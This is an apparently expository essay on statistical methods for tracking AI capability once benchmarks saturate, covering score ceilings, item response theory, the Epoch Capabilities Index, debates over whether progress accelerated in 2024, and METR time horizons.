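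The built-in limit probably explains much of why the estimated pace depends on the accuracy threshold. In their model, the computing power needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and only 0.67 months for 88%, where older methods are almost at their limit.

If wrong labels hold ImageNet scores down, the model attributes the missing accuracy to something else, such as weak returns from more data. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that methods improved at a constant yearly rate, because they had too little data to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. The model can estimate average progress over a decade, but it can't show whether the 2022 slowdown was real.

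A simpler option is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, so that a model's score rises steadily with its capability until it reaches 100%, without slowing down first. Ho and colleagues tried this for language benchmarks, following David Owen's 2024 study of how predictable benchmark scores are. The line did about as well as the S-curve on scores held back from the fit.

This is a problem for correcting a trend because a slowdown between 85% and 95% is a normal effect of the test under the S-curve, but a real slowdown in capability under the cut-off line. If we can't tell from the scores which form is right, we can't tell from them how much of the slowdown to correct.

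### Treating a full score as a lower bound

A test can't separate a very good model from an extremely good one if both get everything right, as Ho and colleagues point out. Censored regression, also called Tobit regression, builds this into the fit. It assumes that each system has an unlimited underlying score y* that follows the trend plus random noise:

y* = β₀ + β₁t + noise

The observed score is y* if y* is below the maximum M, and M otherwise. For given values of β₀ and β₁, the method calculates the probability of the exact score for each system below the maximum, and the probability of y* being M or more for each system at the maximum. The estimates are the values of β₀ and β₁ that make all the observations together most probable. A full score therefore pulls the fitted line up if the line is too low, but hardly pulls it down if the line is far above M.

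The method suits a test like the word-list experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which many people reached the maximum of 12 words and any lower count is a fair measure of what someone remembered.

The method's main assumption is that every score below the maximum is accurate, apart from ordinary noise. The standard version also assumes that the noise is normally distributed with the same spread throughout. This second assumption matters most when many scores are at the maximum, because the method then relies on the assumed distribution to estimate how far above the maximum those scores would have been.

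Average scores on AI benchmarks usually violate the main assumption of censored regression, that scores below 100% are exact, because wrong reference answers distort them even when they are well below 100%. The last score in the earlier series is only 95.5%, so censored regression treats every score as exact and gives the same flattened line as ordinary regression.

An analyst could treat every score above some lower cut-off as "at least this good", but no convenient cut-off exists. With a floor of 3%, preserving 90% of the true speed would require a cut-off of 70%. The first score in the earlier series is already 73.7%, so all five systems would count as "at least 70%", leaving nothing to estimate a slope from.

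Short tests with sound answer keys are better candidates. AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers also use as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. A system that solves each problem with 90% probability has about a 4% chance of a perfect score, while a system at 98% has a 55% chance. A perfect score is therefore fairly good evidence that a system is above 90%, but it doesn't distinguish 98% from 99.9%.

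But a logistic regression on the numbers of right and wrong answers is simpler for counts like these. It handles perfect scores without clipping, accounts for the number of questions and can include a ceiling, although the ceiling still has to be measured.

One commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, using task lengths estimated from the projects' edit histories. By this method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the time horizon at 50% success from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark's highest achievable score was clearly below 100%, and as long as that ceiling was unknown, the results "could really be anything." The score did rise by 13 points, but the nearly sixfold increase in time horizon depends on how one treats the last few percent of the scale.

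### Comparing the solutions themselves

The simulation in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* showed that systems' solutions can sometimes distinguish them when their scores no longer do. The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and its main test used models from late 2025 and early 2026.

For each half-year, the researchers used the models from the previous half-year as references. They drew up to 100 items in each field, spread across levels of difficulty, from those that the three best reference models had all solved. They measured each model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items using item response theory, which estimates model ability and item difficulty together.

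The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model decided which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. They compared reference models of known ability to learn how large a difference in ability a given preference for one model's solutions represented. They then compared new models with the reference models to place the new ones on the same scale.

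The table compares the method's mean squared error with that of the baseline, which gives every new model the average ability of the reference models:

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

When applied to each field separately, the statistical test, which also penalised unstable predictions, showed a significant improvement over the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. In both fields, models use software tools to work through a task in many steps, so a solution contains more information about how the model reached it.

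The other methods did much worse. Measuring surface features such as length and style gave an error of 0.86. Comparing numerical summaries of the texts, or asking a judge to score one solution at a time, gave 1.01. None was significantly better than the baseline across the four fields. The useful information seems to appear only when a judge compares two solutions to the same problem.

Much of that information is in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. This could limit the method, because companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. But in coding, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested with their reasoning hidden.

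The fivefold overall improvement is measured against a baseline that assumes no progress. A forecast that adds the previous half-year's average gain would be a tougher comparison. Pairwise judging would be useful even if it only matched that forecast, because it is based on what the new models did, while the forecast assumes the steady progress that the analyst is trying to verify.

The predictions failed by a wide margin on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other new models. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For comparison, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the strongest mathematics models in the study's samples for 2023 and late 2024, are only 1.1 units apart.

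Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, but that was still far higher than for the other models, and the reduction could be due to chance. The extra text wasn't the whole problem, because the relationship between a solution's appearance and its author's ability had changed.

The judge's error was also in the worst direction for correcting a flat trend, because it underestimated improvement that a score ceiling already hides. An analyst who saw mathematics scores level off in early 2025 and used pairwise judging as an independent check could have taken the low estimates as confirmation of a slowdown, while mathematical ability was rising sharply.

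## Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Stretching the scale, fitting a limit and treating full scores as lower bounds all use a single test on which the best systems already score near the maximum. Researchers can also add harder tests, but the scores alone don't show whether 40% on a new test is better than 90% on the old one. If some systems have taken both tests, their results show how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then put all the systems on a joined scale, a single capability scale estimated from many benchmarks that have some tested systems in common.

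### Item response theory

The method comes from educational testing, where different students often answer different questions. Their total scores aren't comparable, because getting seven of ten easy questions right may take less ability than getting five of ten hard ones right. Item response theory addresses this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), most large national and international school assessments, such as PISA, use it.

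In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The curve σ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Statisticians call an assumed curve of this kind a link function. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. The log odds of a right answer are θ − b.

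Suppose ten questions have difficulty 0 and ten others have difficulty 2. A student who gets seven of the easier questions right has log odds of ln(7/3), so the estimated ability is 0.85. Another student who gets five of the harder questions right has even odds at difficulty 2, so the estimated ability is 2, which is higher despite the lower score.

Two refinements are common. A slope a, also called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, so the formula becomes σ(a(θ − b)). A guessing level c raises the bottom of the curve:

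P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. This calculation assumes that one ability governs every question and that, for a student of known ability, success on one question doesn't change the chance of success on another. Questions about the same reading passage often violate the second assumption.

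### From questions to whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems, but treat each benchmark as if it were one question and use the average score instead of a right or wrong answer:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when C equals D. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them, so α is high.

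Systems that have taken more than one test link those tests on a common scale. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. System X scores 50% on it and system Y scores 88%, which puts X at 0 and Y at 2. On a new test, Y scores 27% and a later system, Z, scores 88%. If the new test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is 3 and Z is at 5. X and Z are then five units apart, although they never took the same test.

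But if the new test has a slope of 2, the same scores give it a difficulty of 2.5 and put Z at only 3.5. A second shared system can show which slope is right. One with a capability of 3 would score 50% on the new test in the first case and 73% in the second. With no shared systems, adding any amount to both the new test's difficulty and the capability of every system that took it would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

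For this reason, Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs and averaged just over seven scores per model. Anthropic adapted the method for internal use and added many benchmarks of its own. Its figures can't be compared directly with public ones because too little connects the two sets of data, according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

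The fitting program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large values. Without such a penalty, a system with only perfect scores would have infinite estimated capability.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every gap C − D, and therefore the fit, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the fit unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. These numbers mean nothing by themselves, and a trend on the scale is informative only when compared with another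 trend or with the gap between known models.

### The measured pace

Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Release dates play no part in estimating the capabilities, so the roughly straight line that Ho and colleagues found isn't built into the method. (Whether a unit at the top of the scale stands for as much progress as a unit at the bottom is a separate matter.)

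The estimated pace of progress depends little on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more. Their main analysis begins in 2023, and adding the few earlier results lowers the estimate to 0.42.

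They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Capabilities estimated from such benchmarks were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from benchmarks that no leading company had reported. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. It is therefore less likely that the scale as a whole is greatly inflated, but individual tests could still be contaminated.

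The yearly savings in training computation, which they put at about sixfold, take another step. Let F be the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They assume that

C = k ln F + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b measures the quality of the training methods. Within a family of models that share methods and data, only F varies, so the family's results show k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

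Both numbers in that exponent are in units of the scale, so the arbitrary choice of unit cancels out, but the uncertainty in k remains. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly saving, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12, which implies a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out, which is partly why their range extends from no saving to 50-fold. Other methods don't narrow the range much. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold, and a single regression on computation and date gives about 20-fold.

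### Detecting a change of pace

A longer trend line also makes it possible to look for accelerations. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments to the record-setting models, and the fitted break between them fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. This increase fell just short of the doubling they had decided to require before counting a change as an acceleration. With the earlier data included, the speed-up is about 1.7-fold. Its causes remain in dispute.

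Simulations tested how quickly the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The simulated models improved steadily, then suddenly began improving two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model took a quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, but raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

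In simulations without any acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of its detections would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation, not as proof.

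The simulations also favor the method because the simulated scores came from the same S-curve that the program later fitted, with no wrong reference answers. Ho and colleagues discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. The detection times therefore apply when there are enough suitable tests with sound answer keys.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, where most of the paper's authors work, maintains a running version of the scale. It launched the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, to follow capabilities over longer periods and possibly reveal changes in the pace of progress. The current version differs from the 2025 paper in several ways, which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* and Epoch AI's *Methodology* set out:

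| | 2025 paper | Index in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
| Bottom of the curve | 0% | Guessing level |
| Top of the curve | 100% | Score ceiling, if the error rate is known |
| Method of fitting | Least squares | Bayesian |

Epoch AI introduced the Bayesian fit in November 2026. It produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

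The slopes help explain why some benchmarks saturate quickly. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. But to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

According to data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, the record among reasoning models had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among earlier, non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the best models cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in less than a year and the useful range of WeirdML in two and a half years.

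The record has risen further since. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extended to mid-November, the September trend predicts 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the new record is at the upper edge of what steady progress would produce. The comparison is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI changed its fitting method between the two dates.

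### Ceilings on a joined scale

Joining benchmarks doesn't by itself remove their ceilings. In the basic formula, every score can approach 100%, and the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues also tried has the same upper limit. They acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, but neither curve accounts for this.

On a test with slope 1 and difficulty 0, two systems with true scores of 90% and 99% have capabilities of 2.20 and 4.60, a gap of 2.40. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong and both systems lose credit for their right answers on those items, their measured scores fall to 86.4% and 95.0%. The formula then gives capabilities of 1.85 and 2.95, a gap of 1.10, which is less than half the true gap.

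A harder test with just as many wrong answers does much less damage:

| Difficulty of the test | True scores | Recorded scores | Apparent distance (true distance 2.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 99% | 86.4% and 95.0% | 1.10 |
| 3.4 | 23.1% and 76.8% | 22.2% and 73.7% | 2.29 |

A harder test, rather than the joining itself, protects the scale from ceiling effects. If the best systems are near the ceiling on every benchmark, the joined scale flattens too.

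Old tests still affect the fit after harder ones arrive. Suppose the harder tests have correctly placed the two systems at 2.20 and 4.60. An S-curve through their recorded scores on the old test has a slope of 0.46 instead of 1, and it predicts that a system of capability 0 will score 70%, when it actually scores 48%. No curve of this form fits all three scores, so the program has to compromise between the old test's slope and difficulty and the systems' capabilities.

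This kind of misfit can be useful, because it can expose a ceiling. If systems keep improving on harder tests while their scores on the old one stay near 95%, a ceiling becomes a more likely explanation than a real slowdown. An analyst could then give the old test its own upper limit u, so that

score = u × σ(α(C − D))

and estimate u with more confidence than from a trend in time, since other benchmarks help determine C. The estimate still assumes that the tests measure the same ability. Systems might have become better at hard mathematics without improving at whatever the old test requires.

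Epoch AI instead sets the maximum score from known error rates. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of problems in its first three tiers and 40% in the hardest tier. The highest fair score on the first three tiers is therefore 57%, and a recorded score of 40% counts as 70%.

In the 4% example, dividing both recorded scores by 0.96 restores the true distance of 2.40. If Epoch AI instead estimated the error rate at 3%, the distance would be 1.78. If it estimated 5%, the better system's adjusted score would be slightly over 100%. Because the index clips scores at 99.9%, the distance would then be 4.60, nearly twice the true value.

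The Bayesian version is more exposed to this problem than the original. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates how precisely a single score locates a system by dividing the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve at that point. For example, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier places a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. The curve is about five times as steep at 50% as at 95%, so if the noise is the same at both scores, the margin of error at 95% is about five times as wide.

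The index now assumes that noise shrinks toward both ends of the range, in proportion to √(s(1 − s)) for an expected score s. A score of 95% is then only 2.3 times less precise than one of 50%, so it counts for more in the fit than before. The assumption is reasonable for chance variation, but the error caused by wrong reference answers doesn't shrink near the top of the range.

Perfect scores also cause difficulty, because in the new fit a score affects the capability estimate in proportion to its log odds. Clipping a perfect score at 99.9% gives it log odds of 6.9, while clipping at 99.99% would give 9.2. The same change would hardly matter in a least-squares fit, where it would move the score by only 0.09 percentage points. Tim H (2026) raised the issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the new method's publication.

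### The hardest benchmarks

The newest benchmarks are often so hard that few systems have reached the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the hardest benchmarks are far beyond the best models of late 2025, but they think these difficulty estimates are somewhat too high.

Suppose systems at 2.0 and 2.5 on the scale take a new 100-question test and get one and two questions right, respectively. The curve through these scores has a slope of 1.4 and puts the test's difficulty at 5.3. If the second system had got three right, the slope would be 2.2 and the difficulty 4.1. One lucky answer changes the difficulty estimate by 1.2 units, or more than two years of progress at 0.55 units a year. The errors also tend to overstate difficulty, since scores near zero rule out an easy test but not an extremely hard one.

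Faulty problems make a hard benchmark look harder than it is. If 43% of the problems are broken, a system with a true score of 20% gets 11.4%. On a test with a slope of 1, this adds about 0.66 units to the apparent difficulty unless someone corrects for the faults.

The first system to do well on such a benchmark may get too high a capability estimate, which may fall once other systems have taken the test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value can shift even if its own results haven't changed, because every new score affects the whole fit. The latest part of a joined trend is therefore the least settled. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 was at 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current pace.

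### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't have published results for individual questions, and they wanted as wide a range of difficulties as possible. As a result, a short mathematics competition counts as much in their fit as MMLU, which has 16,000 questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the scale, although the questions and answers would be the same.

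Average scores also don't show what causes a ceiling. In the 4% example, suppose the test has 100 questions and four have wrong reference answers. An item response model fitted to the results for each question would rate those four as extremely hard, because both strong and weak systems fail them, so they would have almost no effect on the estimated abilities. The two systems score 90% and 99% on the other 96 questions, so the distance between them would again be 2.40, even if no one had found the faulty questions.

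The remedy works less well if some systems reproduce errors in the answer key, as ImageNet classifiers sometimes do, because a simple statistical model would count these matches as evidence of ability.

Question-level data are becoming easier to find. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each, and published every answer. Their results give some support for putting capability benchmarks on a single scale. For instance, a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Safety benchmarks often gave conflicting results even when they were supposed to measure the same thing, so there is much less reason to put them on one scale.

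Such agreement is easier to get from very mixed models than from the leaders alone. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a far larger model is usually better at almost everything. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation among leading models. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. If the collection gains many coding benchmarks and few visual ones, the joined trend will increasingly follow progress in coding.

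Separate scales for separate abilities would avoid this, but they are harder to estimate. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten fitting runs reached a different solution from the rest, which moved the predicted dates for matching various groups of people by a few months to several years. Chen and colleagues describe one source of ambiguity in statistical models of several abilities. Rotating all the axes together can leave every predicted score unchanged, so the analyst must choose their direction as well as the zero point and the unit.

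## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

On the joined scale, the record has recently risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. These rates mean that AI is now improving more than twice as fast only if a point near the top of the scale stands for as much improvement as a point near the bottom, and it isn't obvious that benchmark scores can show that it does.

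### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because each scratches the one before it. The steps are very unequal, since diamond is several times as hard as corundum. On an interval scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as one for length or time, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

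To say that progress got faster is to compare two differences, this year's gain and last year's, so it takes an interval scale. The table relabels one record in two ways that keep the order of the systems:

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | Speeding up |
| Square root | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | Slowing down |

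Relabelling each level with the date it was first reached turns any rising record into a straight line. The shape of a single curve therefore can't prove an acceleration unless something else establishes the distances between levels. Showing that capability grows exponentially also requires a scale with a true zero, because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor over equal periods.

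### Where the distances come from

One critic applied this to AI in a forum essay in August 2026. The argument has three premises:

1. Benchmark scores fix only the order of the systems.
2. The link function, the assumed curve that turns ability into an expected score, supplies the distances between them.
3. Other link functions may fit the scores equally well.

If all three hold, any measured rate of progress rests partly on an assumption.

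The first premise is true of a single test, but overlapping tests contain more information than it allows. Suppose three systems take two tests:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on test 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Score on test 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Position with the usual S-curve | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position on a stretched scale | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The score on test 1 rises from 50% to 73% from A to B, and the score on test 2 rises by the same amount, also from 50% to 73%, from B to C. If both tests have the same curve, apart from a shift for difficulty, the two steps must be equally long, whatever the curve's shape. This rules out the stretched scale, so the scores determine the distances.

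The joined scale, however, lets each benchmark have its own slope. If test 2 is half as steep as test 1, the same rise in score covers twice the distance on the scale. The stretched scale then fits all six scores perfectly, but it needs a lopsided curve that takes half a unit to rise from 27% to 50% and a whole unit to rise from 50% to 73%. More systems and more tests would leave less freedom to stretch the scale, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The critic doubts that they do, and has some reason to. For example, a benchmark made of many easy tasks and many very hard ones would have a curve with a flat stretch in the middle. If each benchmark can have any rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the systems.

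The third premise is plausible. Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line cut off at both ends stays within the same limits, and the critic maintains that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% are equal steps on the S-curve, but on the straight line the second is about two-thirds the size of the first, so steady progress on the S-curve becomes a slowdown on the line.

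The critic concedes that changing the link function would alter the broad picture very little. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a plot of the ranks looks much the same. This supports the index's picture of which models are far ahead and which are far behind, but it gives much less support to its picture of changes in pace, because two scales can be highly correlated and still disagree about pace. For example, an imaginary record might gain one unit at each of its first five steps and two units at each of the next five. Its pace doubles, but it still has a correlation of 0.99 with its own ranks.

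### The acceleration of 2024

That disagreement is mainly about 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments to the record score on its index between December 2021 and December 2025, and the best-fitting break fell on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could lie between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two segments did better than a single line in 80–90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

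The critic's rival explanation is that scores may climb faster, even if systems improve steadily, because newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply between systems. Designers build benchmarks to separate the systems of their day, which may make new benchmarks sharper than old ones. The critic estimates that those released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as earlier ones.

The fit estimates each benchmark's slope and counts a gain on a steep test for less, so steeper new tests don't automatically produce a false acceleration. But this correction can fall short because the fitting program penalised large slopes. The critic finds that newer benchmarks are about twice as steep without that penalty. Suppose a new test has a true slope of 2 and the penalty lowers the estimate to 1.5. A climb from 27% to 73% then counts as 1.33 units of capability instead of 1. If this happened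 on all the newer tests and none of the older ones, a true speed-up of 1.4 would look like 1.85. This crude calculation suggests that the penalty could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

The mix of tests also changed. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared that year. The top of the scale may therefore measure a somewhat different ability from the bottom. Progress in mathematics could have sped up sharply while progress in other areas did not.

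Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the result on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well each predicted the following six months.

| Measure | Sped up? | The critic's alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Newer tests are sharper and favour reasoning |
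| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Yes | The task set joins short and long tasks that differ in sharpness |
| Index of mathematics tests | Yes | The only test from before 2024 is 30–40% less sharp than the others |
| WeirdML | No | It is a single test with low sharpness, so nothing changes partway |

On the three measures that sped up, a separate straight line for reasoning models fit the data best. That line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the form of the speed-up is uncertain.

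Three of the four measures agree, but the mathematics index shares tests with the main index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The WeirdML result doesn't settle the question either. The critic expects no acceleration on a single test, but Epoch AI attributes the result to WeirdML allowing only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

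The timing is evidence against crediting reasoning models with the whole acceleration. In the index data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the highest score among non-reasoning models rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to only 127.6 in April 2024, and then to 137.6 by February 2025. The pace rose from about 1 point a year to about 11, and the faster period began five months before the first reasoning model came out. Sharper tests could explain this, and so could better training that helped both kinds of model. The slow year may also be partly due to estimation error, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true value was near the bottom of that range, the earlier pace was about 6 points a year.

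Other scores in the same data support a real jump. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came out within a week of each other in December 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 to Gemini's 135.2. Changes in the tests over the years can't explain a gap between models released so close together, although a choice of tests that favours reasoning could widen it. Ability in mathematics and programming probably did jump in 2024. It is less certain that the general pace doubled, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to check automatically.

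### Measuring capability in human time

METR tried to avoid arbitrary units by measuring tasks in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not depend on the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks it completes.

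To measure the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits the curve

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α is higher for abler models and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. Success is at 50% when the log odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

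GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore an average over quite different tasks, and a model can't be relied on to succeed half the time on any given two-hour task.

A time horizon is much easier to understand than 150 points on an index, and nobody has to choose a zero or a unit. But although human time is a ratio scale, it isn't necessarily a ratio scale of capability. METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every minute represents the same amount of capability, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress before it, back to the first computers. If every doubling does instead, the update was worth 1.3 doublings, compared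 with about 13 between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5. The second interpretation is far more plausible, but the measurements alone don't establish that it's correct.

The critic suspects that the exponential growth has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a steady rise in the difficulty that models can handle would appear as a steady doubling of human time. Task lengths also depend on who does the work. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors. If every task took a tenth as long, the horizons would shrink tenfold and their doubling time would stay the same, but the doubling time would change if familiarity saves proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones.

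METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Long tasks may separate models of similar ability more sharply because they need many steps to succeed in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 54%. Progress on METR's measure speeds up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones, as one would expect if the change in task type caused at least part of the acceleration.

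When the critic changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, the model's estimated horizon fell by about 25% instead of rising. Better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This also suggests that one curve doesn't suit both short and long tasks.

### The top of METR's range

METR's measure has no maximum in principle, but its task set limits how long a horizon it can measure. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, METR reported that the expanded set was already nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of about 60 hours.

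When a model can complete all but a few of the tasks, the method of analysis starts to affect the result. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction had a smaller effect on older models, so it changed the trend as well as the individual values. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

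Faulty tasks are a greater problem at high success rates. A 99% time horizon would be more useful for deciding what work to hand over to AI, but METR (2026) calculates that measuring it would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faults capped scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Longer tasks are also expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models might master the tasks before the set is finished.

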